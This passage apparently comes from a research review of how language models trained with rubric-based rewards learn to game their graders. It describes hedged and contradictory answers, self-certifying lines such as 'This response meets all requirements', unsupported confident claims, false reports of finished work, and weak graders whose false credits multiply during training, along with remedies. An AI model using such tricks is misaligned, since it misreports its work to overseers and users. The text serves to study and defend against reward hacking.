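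The closest evidence from training concerns safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, disclaimer credit rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, which added about 2.9 points to the overall score, more than a fifth of its total rise. On HealthBench, disclaimer credit rose less, from 45.4 to 56.2 per cent.

A disclaimer, like a hedge, is attractive because it can follow almost any advice. "Care at home is enough, but see a doctor if you are worried" might earn some credit whichever recommendation the rubric rewards. However, the two parts of that sentence don't contradict each other, and telling a patient to see a doctor is often right.

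The answers did not become safer overall with the extra disclaimers. Rubric-free safety ratings fell slightly on the medical test prompts and barely changed on HealthBench. In separate rubric-free comparisons by GPT-5.4, the trained policy's win rate on safety fell below one half in all four main medical and science runs. The disclaimers may have helped a little while the growing number of false claims did more harm, but these ratings can't separate the two effects.

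Roy and colleagues have one language model write answers that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. One of the model's six strategies is to use qualifiers to avoid being wrong while giving the reader nothing to act on. Another model then checks whether high-scoring answers are gaming the criterion. Its list of warning signs includes "pervasive strategic hedging", which means staying vague throughout to avoid any verifiable claim.

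A vague answer makes no definite recommendation, while a contradictory one makes two, so they are different tricks. The attacks succeeded 46.4 per cent of the time against PReMISE's initial rubrics, but this figure combines all the strategies and doesn't measure how well hedging works on its own.

Research on mathematics graders is a less direct comparison. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained against a small model fine-tuned to check answers learned to exploit it by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. After about 450 training iterations, the training reward had clearly diverged from GPT-4o's scores. A grader that accepts a lone brace might also accept a list of three candidate answers, but these exploits don't show whether it would.

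### The cost of demanding one answer

A simple remedy is to give credit only for a single recommendation. One way Roy and colleagues repair criteria is by adding clauses that tell the grader what not to reward. For the toddler, such a clause could read, "Give no credit if the answer also says that home care is enough for the same symptoms." The words "for the same symptoms" allow an answer to earn credit when it gives different advice for different symptoms.

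Together, their repairs reduced the success rate of attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent, with little loss of agreement between graders. They did not train a policy on the repaired rubrics, so the effect on learned hedging is unknown.

A stricter rule against hedging can reward false confidence. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) give language models a question and a small set of documents, and ask them to write a rubric. The question demands a definite conclusion that the documents do not support. For example, one question asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, stated as a single percentage without hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, and only very uncertain evidence about patients already in hospital.

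In this example, Claude Sonnet's rubric gives 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for expressing no uncertainty, and 20 for answering 0.0 per cent on prevention. Another criterion rewards a definite number for hospital patients but accepts either 0.0 or roughly 50 per cent. An answer that asserted 0.0 per cent scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no basis for an estimate scored 36.

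To see how common this is, Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write an answer to exploit it. An attempt succeeded if the answer made unsupported claims but scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 questions, Opus 5 exploited between 8 and 26 per cent of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 harder questions, it exploited a generic rubric favouring decisive answers 64 per cent of the time. It never succeeded against rubrics that followed a prepared list of what the evidence did and did not support.

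The last result is partly built into the experiment, because the model that checked for violations used the same lists. The rates also depend heavily on which model does the checking. When a different model checked the same rubrics, answers and scores from one set of tests, the exploitation rate rose from 33.3 to 75.6 per cent. Opus 5 could also read the rubric, which a policy in ordinary training can't. The experiment shows that demanding a definite answer can reward a false one, but not how quickly a model would learn the exploit in training.

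A reward can also favour confident claims because nothing checks whether they are true. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training teaches a model to bluff. Its reward gives the policy credit for declaring that a statement is derivable or a program is correct, whether or not it is. This favours bluffing whenever a bluff is rewarded more often than the honest alternative succeeds.

Qin and colleagues cite earlier work that avoids forcing a choice by using three levels of reward, for correct, uncertain and incorrect answers. Suppose a correct recommendation earns 1 point, an admission that the evidence doesn't settle the matter earns 0, and a wrong recommendation costs λ points. If the policy is right with probability *p*, committing earns

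$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the policy should commit when it is more than 50 per cent sure. With λ = 4, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure, so at 60 per cent it does better to admit uncertainty.

The penalty also discourages contradictory answers. Suppose the grader credits the right half of a contradictory answer nine times in ten and penalises the wrong half equally often. The answer then earns 0.9 − 0.9λ, which is zero when λ = 1 and −2.7 when λ = 4. The penalty only works if the grader looks for wrong recommendations as readily as for right ones. If it penalises the wrong half only half the time, hedging earns 0.4 when λ = 1, twice the 0.2 that the policy earns by committing to an answer it is 60 per cent confident in.

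Too large a penalty would teach the policy to express uncertainty even when the answer is clear. Qin and colleagues' benchmark includes 48 questions that the documents do answer, 36 of them written to resemble the unanswerable ones. Each comes with a correct answer, an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer, so developers can check whether a rubric gives too much credit for refusing.

They also found that a rule against overclaiming has to cover negative claims as well as positive ones. For a question about whether vitamin D reduces mortality, their first list of unsupported claims did not rule out a confident "no", even though the evidence was too weak to settle the question and included a statistically significant result pointing the other way. They revised the list to reject both an unsupported "yes" and an unsupported "no".

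Medical advice often has to recommend an action even when the diagnosis is uncertain. A doctor who thinks meningitis unlikely may still send the toddler to hospital, because missing it would be far worse than an unnecessary trip. A criterion for such cases could require one recommended action for each situation the answer describes, while allowing uncertainty about the cause. The calibrated and conditional answers in the table would pass, and the contradictory one would fail.

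## Can an answer score by claiming that it meets the rubric?

A policy can earn credit by making claims about its own answer, for example by ending with "This response meets all your requirements." This self-certification can work when the grader has only the text to judge by. In the best-measured case, a small model trained on a rubric-based reward came to add explicit claims of compliance to about a tenth of its answers on one test, and it followed that test's instructions less reliably than before.

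### Why a claim can pass for evidence

A grader can judge many criteria just by reading the answer. If the rubric asks for the symptoms that call for an ambulance, the grader only has to find them in the text. But some criteria concern a measurable property of the text, a document outside it, or the work that went into it. A claim in the answer about any of these may be false, so it doesn't prove that the criterion is met.

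Suppose a parent wants a note of at most 200 words telling a babysitter how to look after a feverish 12 kg toddler. All three claims below are false.

| Criterion | Claim in the answer | Reality | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within 200 words | "This note is within the 200-word limit." | The note has 231 words | Counting the words |
| Takes the dose from a published guideline | "This dose follows the national guideline." | The guideline gives a different dose | Opening the guideline |
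| Checks the dose calculation | "I have double-checked the dose." | The note says 240 mg, at 15 mg per kg | Redoing the sum, which gives 180 mg |

A grader that only reads might accept all of them. Language models are poor at counting words by reading, and they can't open the guideline without a search tool.

A general claim of compliance is also useful to a policy without access to its rubric, because it covers every criterion at once and fits any prompt. Suppose an answer meets six of ten equally weighted criteria, and the grader wrongly credits each of the other four 20 per cent of the time. If a closing claim raises that to 30 per cent, the expected score rises from 0.68 to 0.72. GRPO's rescaling can turn this small gain into a large advantage when the answers are otherwise equal.

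A rule that makes the grader quote its evidence also has to exclude statements that the answer makes about itself. Otherwise, the grader can quote "This note is within the 200-word limit" as evidence that the note meets the limit.

### A policy that learned to certify itself

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, counted such claims after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO using four different rewards. Two rewards came from existing systems, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, whose graders compare answers by reading them. The other two came from versions of Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, whose grader scores one answer at a time and can run short Python programs. Both versions use the same grader, but Liu and Wang trained the rubric-writing model differently for each.

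The table shows results on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and on MulDimIF, a similar test with 1,200 prompts. The second column includes the explicit claims in the third column.

| Reward | IFEval: ends with a summary or self-assessment | IFEval: explicitly claims compliance | IFEval: strict accuracy | MulDimIF: contains a claim | MulDimIF: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
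| None (original policy) | 10 | 1 | 72.1% | 14 | 51.7% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0% | 47 | 51.3% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4% | 228 | 39.3% |
| ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 76.0% | 20 | 58.7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 76.0% | 25 | 55.6% |

Only the Rubric-ARM policy learned to claim on a large scale that its answers met the rubric. Its strict accuracy, the share of prompts on which the whole answer follows every instruction, fell by 8.7 percentage points.

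The added text seems to have caused most of that fall. For example, if a user asks for lower-case text only, ending the answer with "This response meets all requirements" breaks the rule because the sentence starts with a capital letter. IFEval also has a loose score, which tests the answer again without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic markings. The Rubric-ARM policy reached 75.4 per cent on this score, slightly above the original policy's 74.5, so the main part of its answers followed instructions about as well as before.

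The claims are not the only cause, however. The same policy opened 117 answers with a heading or a bold line, compared with 17 for the original, and the loose score removes those lines too. On MulDimIF it failed 63 per cent of the capitalisation instructions, up from 4 per cent. The Rubric-RM policy failed 34 per cent of them while making far fewer claims, which suggests that formatting habits caused many of the failures.

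The Rubric-ARM policy's score on Arena-Hard's pairwise comparisons rose from 52.9 to 62.0, the highest of any policy in the experiment. After a statistical correction for style features such as length and formatting, the gain shrank from 9.1 points to 2.5. The remaining gain could reflect better answers, but it could also come from the answers' claims that they meet the rubric, since the correction doesn't remove the effect of what a sentence says.

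The same reward did not cause this harm under direct preference optimisation (DPO), where strict accuracy rose to 73.9 per cent. For DPO, Liu and Wang sampled eight answers per prompt from the original policy, had the grader pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs. The original policy's answers hardly ever claimed to meet the rubric, so few pairs can have rewarded such claims. GRPO kept sampling from the policy as it changed. With six answers to each of 21,627 prompts, even the original rate of 1 in 541 would produce about 240 claims, and every rewarded claim makes later ones more likely. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Liu and Wang did not count claims in the DPO policy trained with Rubric-ARM.

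It is also unclear why Rubric-ARM was so much more vulnerable than Rubric-RM. Both graders judge answers only by reading them, and Rubric-ARM is more accurate on standard tests of picking the better answer. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The Rubric-RM policy might also have learned to certify its own answers in a longer run, since self-praise was slow to appear in the CHERRL experiments even with a planted bonus for it.

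### What counting can settle

ReVeR's grader checks length by writing and running a program that counts the words, so it doesn't need to rely on a response's claim about its own length. Suppose the babysitter's note has 196 words and the policy adds "This response meets all requirements, including the 200-word limit." The claim's only effect on the count is to add nine words, which brings the total to 205, and a note that would have passed fails.

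Liu and Wang give a real example in which a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. The first answer has 16 and the second has 13. ReVeR's grader counted them with a program and preferred the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's grader had the same rule but preferred the second answer in all six comparisons. According to one of its explanations, only the second answer met the rule, and according to another, neither did. However, neither answer names a college, so ReVeR's grader used a correct count to choose between two answers that both ignored the question.

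The way ReVeR adds up its verdicts makes such rules hard to offset. It divides criteria into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which get a score from 0 to 100. The total is

$$S=h+\frac{m}{101}$$

where *h* is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and *m* is its average score on the principles. The second part is always below 1, so no amount of polish can make up for one failed hard rule. The answer with 16 p's met three hard rules and got 10 on the single principle, for a total of 3 + 10/101 ≈ 3.10. The other answer got 2.00.

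An answer's claim that it meets the rubric can still affect how it is judged on the principles. In Liu and Wang's tests on pairs of answers, 41 to 42 per cent of the pairs tied on the hard rules, so the result depended on the principles.

A program can check counts, capital letters, forbidden words, arithmetic, file formats and whether code runs. The instructions for ReVeR's grader rule out using programs to judge relevance, clarity, tone, usefulness, factual plausibility or the quality of reasoning. The grader therefore can't use them for most of a typical medical rubric, such as whether an answer correctly explains when a rash is dangerous. It also has no search tool, so it couldn't open the guideline in the invented example. It could redo the dose calculation, but it would need a record of what the policy did to tell whether the policy had really checked it.

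A grader that can run programs may still not use them, because it decides which criteria need one, and a confident claim might lead it to skip the check. Programs also fail, and in the examples used to train ReVeR's grader, 29.1 per cent of program calls ended in an error or timed out. The instructions therefore tell the grader never to claim it completed a check when it didn't, and to treat a required property as unmet if there isn't enough evidence for it. Without the second rule, a failed program would leave the grader relying on the answer's claim again.

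These results don't show that the programs kept the ReVeR policies from certifying their own answers. The Rubric-RM policy had no such safeguard and still made only one explicit claim on IFEval. ReVeR's grader also has instructions not to reward confident wording, headings or length for their own sake, and it writes its rubrics differently. A direct test would train two policies against the same ReVeR grader, one with Python switched on and one with it off.

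### Earlier sightings and the criteria against them

Reports of this behaviour go back to 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) noticed gaming early in the training of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They looked through answers with unusually high rewards, grouped the tricks they found into patterns, including flattery and self-evaluation, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. They used this rubric in every later stage of training. Their system can also apply it as a veto, so that an answer flagged for gaming loses its credit on everything else.

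Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training runs. They call this a marked improvement but don't report how often each trick appeared before and after the rubric was introduced.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) saw self-certification in a far larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while training it to follow complex instructions. Its answers included phrases like "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" Their reward was 1 if the grader found every criterion met and 0 otherwise, so a slightly more lenient grader can make an answer much more likely to get the reward. If the grader credits each of seven criteria 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the answer gets the reward 48 per cent of the time. If the grader credits each criterion 95 per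 cent of the time, that rises to 70 per cent.

The grader's instructions may have made the problem worse. After judging each criterion, the grader had to state whether the answer satisfied all requirements, and the policy's stock phrases are almost exact answers to that question. The policy had no access to the question, but training would favour any wording that happened to answer it.

He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The first is that the response is clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the second is that it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They also fine-tuned the grader on human verdicts, which improved its agreement with people. They say the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples rather than counts.

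Those examples are less reassuring than the claim. In both, the remedy stopped the policy from falsely saying that it had met the request, but the answer still didn't meet it. One user asks for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained against the original grader used 14, declared a "total of 5 exclamation points", and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. The policy trained against the fine-tuned grader made no such declaration but used ten. In the other example, a teacher wants five jokes about numbers, with about half mentioning fruit or vegetables. Without the two added criteria, the policy attached notes on how individual jokes met the request and claimed that about half mentioned fruit or vegetables, although four of the five did. With the criteria, the notes and the claim disappeared, but all five jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables.

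How well an anti-gaming criterion works depends on how it affects the reward. In the earlier example, the closing claim raised the score by 0.4 of one criterion on average. If the developers add an eleventh criterion against such claims, with the same weight as the others, making the claim lowers the expected score only when the grader detects it more than 40 per cent of the time. If a detected claim removes the whole reward, a detection rate of about 6 per cent is enough. In AdvancedIF, failing any criterion removes the whole reward, so a good answer can lose everything if the grader wrongly fails it on one criterion.

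The wording of such criteria also matters. *CARE* (2026) automates the search for them by having a language model compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, look for gaming first, and add criteria labelled "Resist" against whatever it finds. It tells the model not to use vague terms and to name the unwanted pattern with a concrete example. By that standard, "weird artifacts" is too vague. A criterion such as "Does the response avoid stating that it meets the user's requirements?" would be easier to judge consistently.

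### Claiming to have finished impossible work

The most serious false claim is that a task is complete when nobody could have completed it. Qin and colleagues' benchmark, ImpossibleRubrics, centers on 169 such tasks. Of these, 25 require a complete list when the documents can't establish that any list is complete. For example, if a parent asks for every trial of a fever medicine and the documents mention four, "This list is complete" is unsupported even if all four entries are right. Another 25 are based on a claim for which the documents contain no citation.

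As the ivermectin example showed, a rubric can reward an unsupported conclusion. Qin and colleagues tested whether a general warning prevents this. They told the models that wrote the rubrics to reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, without hinting that the questions had no answer. The table shows how many of 45 especially hard questions had a rubric that the attacking model could exploit.

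| Model writing the rubrics | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 (36%) | 10 (22%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 19 (42%) | 16 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 (67%) | 22 (49%) |

The warning seems to help, but the evidence is weak. Only the change for Sonnet 5 is statistically significant on its own, and it would not remain significant after a correction for three comparisons. Each figure is also based on a single rubric per question, and a new rubric often gives a different result. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 questions, 27 questions had some rubrics that the attacker could exploit and some that it couldn't.

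The attacker failed completely against rubrics that followed a prepared list of claims, which fits *CARE*'s advice to name the unwanted pattern. But these results, too, show only which claims a rubric would reward, not which ones a policy would learn to make.

Agents carry out tasks as well as write about them. A limited literature search found no controlled measurement of how often rubric-based training leads them to falsely report that they finished the work. If a coding agent writes "All tests pass" and the grader reads only that final message, the agent can earn the credit without running any tests. But an agent's actions usually leave a record. A grader given that record can check the claim by looking for the test run and its output, just as it can check a length limit by counting words.

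### When a summary is honest

Statements about an answer can be useful to the reader and aren't always attempts to win credit. The Rubric-ARM policy ended 133 answers with a summary or self-assessment. Of those endings, 77 made no explicit claim of compliance, and some of the 77 may have been useful. For example, a babysitter might be glad of a last line that repeats the dose and the emergency number. A developer needs to know which tests an agent ran and which failed.

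A good summary makes claims the reader can check, such as "I ran the 12 tests in the payments folder, and two failed," rather than "I have thoroughly tested everything." But a specific claim can still be false, as "Total of 5 exclamation points" was, so the grader has to check it and give credit for what the check finds rather than for the claim itself.

Developers can test whether a grader rewards an answer for claiming to meet the rubric by deleting the sentences in which the answer assesses itself and grading the rest. If the answer then loses credit for accuracy or clarity, the grader was rewarding the claim. The test would need to exclude criteria that ask for a report, such as one requiring an agent to list the files it changed.

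Penalizing all self-assessment would also discourage statements that developers should want. For example, "I could not check this dose against a current guideline" is a comment on the answer, and it gives a parent reason to ask a pharmacist before giving the medicine. A criterion that penalizes only unsupported claims of success would not affect that sentence.

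## How much more gaming does a weaker grader allow?

Better graders catch more false claims and near misses, but they cost more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, its rate of false credits was only two to four times that of GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why errors multiply during training

A grader's error rate depends on the answers it grades as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader's only mistake on the fever rubric is that, nine times in ten, it accepts "watch for any rash" as advice to get emergency help for a rash that doesn't fade under pressure. If 2 per cent of the original policy's answers contain that sentence, a test before training will find false credit in 1.8 per cent of answers. But the false credit raises those answers' scores, so training makes the sentence more common.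 Once 60 per cent of answers contain it, the grader wrongly credits 54 per cent of answers, even though the grader hasn't changed.

Wrongful rejections don't build up the way wrongful acceptances do. If the grader rejects a good sentence, training makes that sentence rarer and moves the policy towards wordings the grader accepts.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this increase on school-level maths problems, where a program could identify wrong answers. The graders received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each grader accepted from a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

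| Grader | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% |

All seven graders became much less reliable, though within each family the larger model declined less. The policies' accuracy on new problems hardly improved. Wang directed the project and reports having checked the results, but Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the paper.

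Which kind of invalid answer spreads first depends on how often the policy already gives it and how often the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on maths problems against seven graders and tracked 14 kinds of answer that don't solve the problem. For each kind, they multiplied its share of the starting policy's answers by the grader's acceptance rate. For example, a kind that makes up 2 per cent of answers and is accepted 60 per cent of the time earns 12 rewards per 1,000 answers, while one that makes up 1 per cent and is accepted 90 per cent of the time earns 9. The policy exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind with the highest product spread first in all 12, while the kind with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only six.

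A more accurate grader can therefore be easier to exploit. One grader had an accuracy of 0.979 before training and another had 0.933, but on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate grader was much more likely to accept some of the 14 kinds.

Such answers are so rare in natural text that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to the policy's fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. Without them, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Near misses on a rubric probably don't need to be added, since ordinary answers already contain many of them.

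### How accurate the graders were at the start

Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate training graders on the original policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared each verdict with the majority vote of their three reference models. The table shows agreement and false credits as shares of all verdicts. The first three rows show the reference models themselves, each compared with the other two.

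| Grader | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: false credits | Science: agreement | Science: false credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 1.5% | 96.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 1.0% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
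| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The two graders in bold were used for training. The paper notes that GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak graders remain common.

Agreement of 83 per cent makes GPT-4o-mini look better than it is, because most criteria are unmet and a grader can agree on those just by rejecting them. At the start of training, the medical policy earned about a quarter of the available points from the reference models, so suppose an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria. GPT-4o-mini would miss 6.8 of the 25 and wrongly credit 10.3 of the other 75. It would give 28.5 credits in total, and 36 per cent of them would be wrong. By the same calculation, 18 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's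 credits would be wrong.

Agreement also doesn't show whether a grader errs toward leniency or strictness. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agrees with the reference models slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does, but it gives about one and a half times as many false credits. GPT-OSS-20B might therefore be the safer grader for training.

### What share of new credits is false?

To follow these errors through training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. It covers only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader credits on the test prompts now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

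$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,n_k\,j_k}{\sum_k w_k\,n_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the criterion's weight. *n<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the training grader newly credits the criterion and 0 if not, and *j<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if all three reference models reject it and 0 if not. If the training grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three reference models reject 65 of them, the rate is 65 per cent. A credit that only two of the three reject doesn't count as false, so the measure is fairly cautious.

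The table compares the exploitation rate in the four main runs with a rough estimate of how many credits were false before training. The estimates use the calculation above, with 25 of every 100 criteria met in medicine and 30 in science.

| Subject | Training grader | Estimated false share of all credits before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 36% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
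| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 44% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B's rate stayed close to the level expected from its errors before training, so there is little sign that the policy learned to exploit it. GPT-4o-mini's rate started near its expected level and then rose well above it. In science, both graders' rates began above their expected levels, perhaps because new credits tend to involve borderline criteria, where graders make more mistakes.

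The rate under GPT-4o-mini could have risen without any increase in false credits. Suppose that 100 new credits early in training include 39 false ones. If the policy later makes fewer real improvements, a checkpoint might add another 39 false credits but only 21 sound ones. The rate would then rise from 39 to 65 per cent (39/60). A credit also counts as new each time a criterion loses and regains it, so some new credits come from chance variation between answers.

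However, the total number of falsely credited criteria grew during training. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose sharply, while the reference models' scores rose much less and then levelled off. The sevenfold difference between the two graders comes from adding up the falsely credited criteria over both subjects and all checkpoints. Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit 2.1 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B in medicine and 3.6 times as often in science.

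### What the weaker grader cost

Training with the weak grader still improved the policy. In medicine, the reference models' score for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 24.6 per cent to a peak of 37.9 and was still 36.0 at step 450. In science it rose from 30.2 to 35.7 and ended at 35.3.

HealthBench provides a separate check for the medical runs, with a different grader, GPT-4.1. The scores here are for 1,000 of its prompts.

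| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

For the first 50 steps, the choice of grader made no difference. The policy trained with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, then peaked at step 200 and lost 19 per cent of its gain by step 450. (The paper's text gives 25 per cent, but its table of scores gives 19.) The policy trained with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, peaked at step 350 and lost only about 3 per cent of its gain. By the end, the GPT-4o-mini policy had improved about three fifths as much as the GPT-OSS-120B policy. Stopping the GPT-4o-mini run at step 200 would have raised that to about three quarters, but the grader's own scores did not indicate a need to stop.

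Rubric-free ratings show a larger difference. On the seven-point scale, the overall rating of medical answers fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the strong grader couldn't make up for gaps in the medical rubric. Some of the difference between graders may come from length, because the rubric-free ratings favoured shorter answers and answers lengthened more with the weak grader.

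### How far to trust the comparison

These exploitation rates depend on the reference models, which agree only partly with human experts. Each of the three reference models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the reference models, so some of the 15 to 28 per cent of new credits counted as false under that grader may be correct. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because the experts also disagreed with it more often. However, the experts used different rubrics and judged answers from older GPT-4 models, so their verdicts don't directly test the policies in these runs.

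Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but they repeated the GPT-4o-mini medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and climbed by about 25 points, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They did not replicate the GPT-OSS-120B results in this way.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is a weak grader by 2026 standards. GPT-5-mini gives fewer than half as many false credits in science. The runs therefore show how badly a weak grader can fail, and a developer who chose a newer small model would probably see less gaming.

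### When the policy outgrows its grader

Graders and the policies they train are both improving. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed grader. The grader could solve about two thirds of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

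The policy's accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the grader became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The grader's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the grader by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the policy began gaming it sooner.

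That result has two possible explanations, because a weaker grader is less accurate and also has less of an advantage over the policy. Wang tried to separate the two. A 3-billion-parameter grader has a bigger advantage over a 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter grader has over a 1.5-billion-parameter one. If that advantage mattered most, the first pair should have taken longer to reach the study's main threshold for gaming. Instead, it reached the threshold 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that the grader's own quality matters more.

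Wang tested only 12 policy-grader pairs, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The grader was at least as large as the policy in 11 of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about graders smaller than the policy.

Larger policies also showed no sign of gaming a fixed grader more in the rubric experiments. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini gave policies of all three sizes similar final scores, but the reference models scored the larger ones higher. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency with smaller policies. Late in their medical runs without dropout, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 57.6 per cent of criteria for the policy with 1.7 billion parameters, 47.1 per cent for the 4-billion policy and 40.4 per cent for the 8-billion policy. A more capable policy actually meets more criteria, which leaves fewer for the grader to credit by mistake. These policies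 are all still small, though, and a much stronger one might find grader mistakes that these did not.

### Training, averaging and auditing

Fine-tuning a small grader to imitate a strong one is a cheaper way to improve grading than buying a larger model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these graders reasoned in writing before scoring, and others scored directly. After fine-tuning, the two kinds differed only slightly in accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

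In training, policies learned to game the direct graders, and their scores from the reference fell. Giving the direct graders a rubric written by the reference didn't solve the problem. Policies trained with the reasoning graders instead got very high scores from the reference by learning to deceive it. One of them, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, also won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the usual judge.

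The reference grader that was deceived is the same model that performed well as the strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, compared with about 475 in the main medical run. They also used a single overall score, which is probably easier to raise by deception than a score based on a long list of specific criteria. Their result is still a reason not to treat a rising reference score as proof of better answers. People can also deliberately manipulate language-model graders by inserting text into an answer.

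Averaging several verdicts from one grader doesn't prevent gaming. Kenton and colleagues' grader judged every answer eight times, and the policy received the average as its reward. Averaging reduces random variation, but if a grader accepts "watch for any rash" nine times in ten, the average will still be about 0.9. A panel of different models could do better where its members make different mistakes, but none of these experiments used a panel to supply the training reward.

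Kenton and colleagues had more success when they also trained the policy to act as a critic that tries to convince the grader an answer is wrong. The grader's verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers. However, without a word limit the critic gamed the grader too, learning to win almost every time by writing long objections. It would also be harder to judge a critic's objections in open-ended tasks, which often have no single right answer.

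A strong grader could also recheck only some of a weak grader's work, which *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests on programming and number problems. If the strong grader costs 20 times as much, rechecking one answer in 20 doubles the cost of grading, while using the strong grader for every answer multiplies it by 20.

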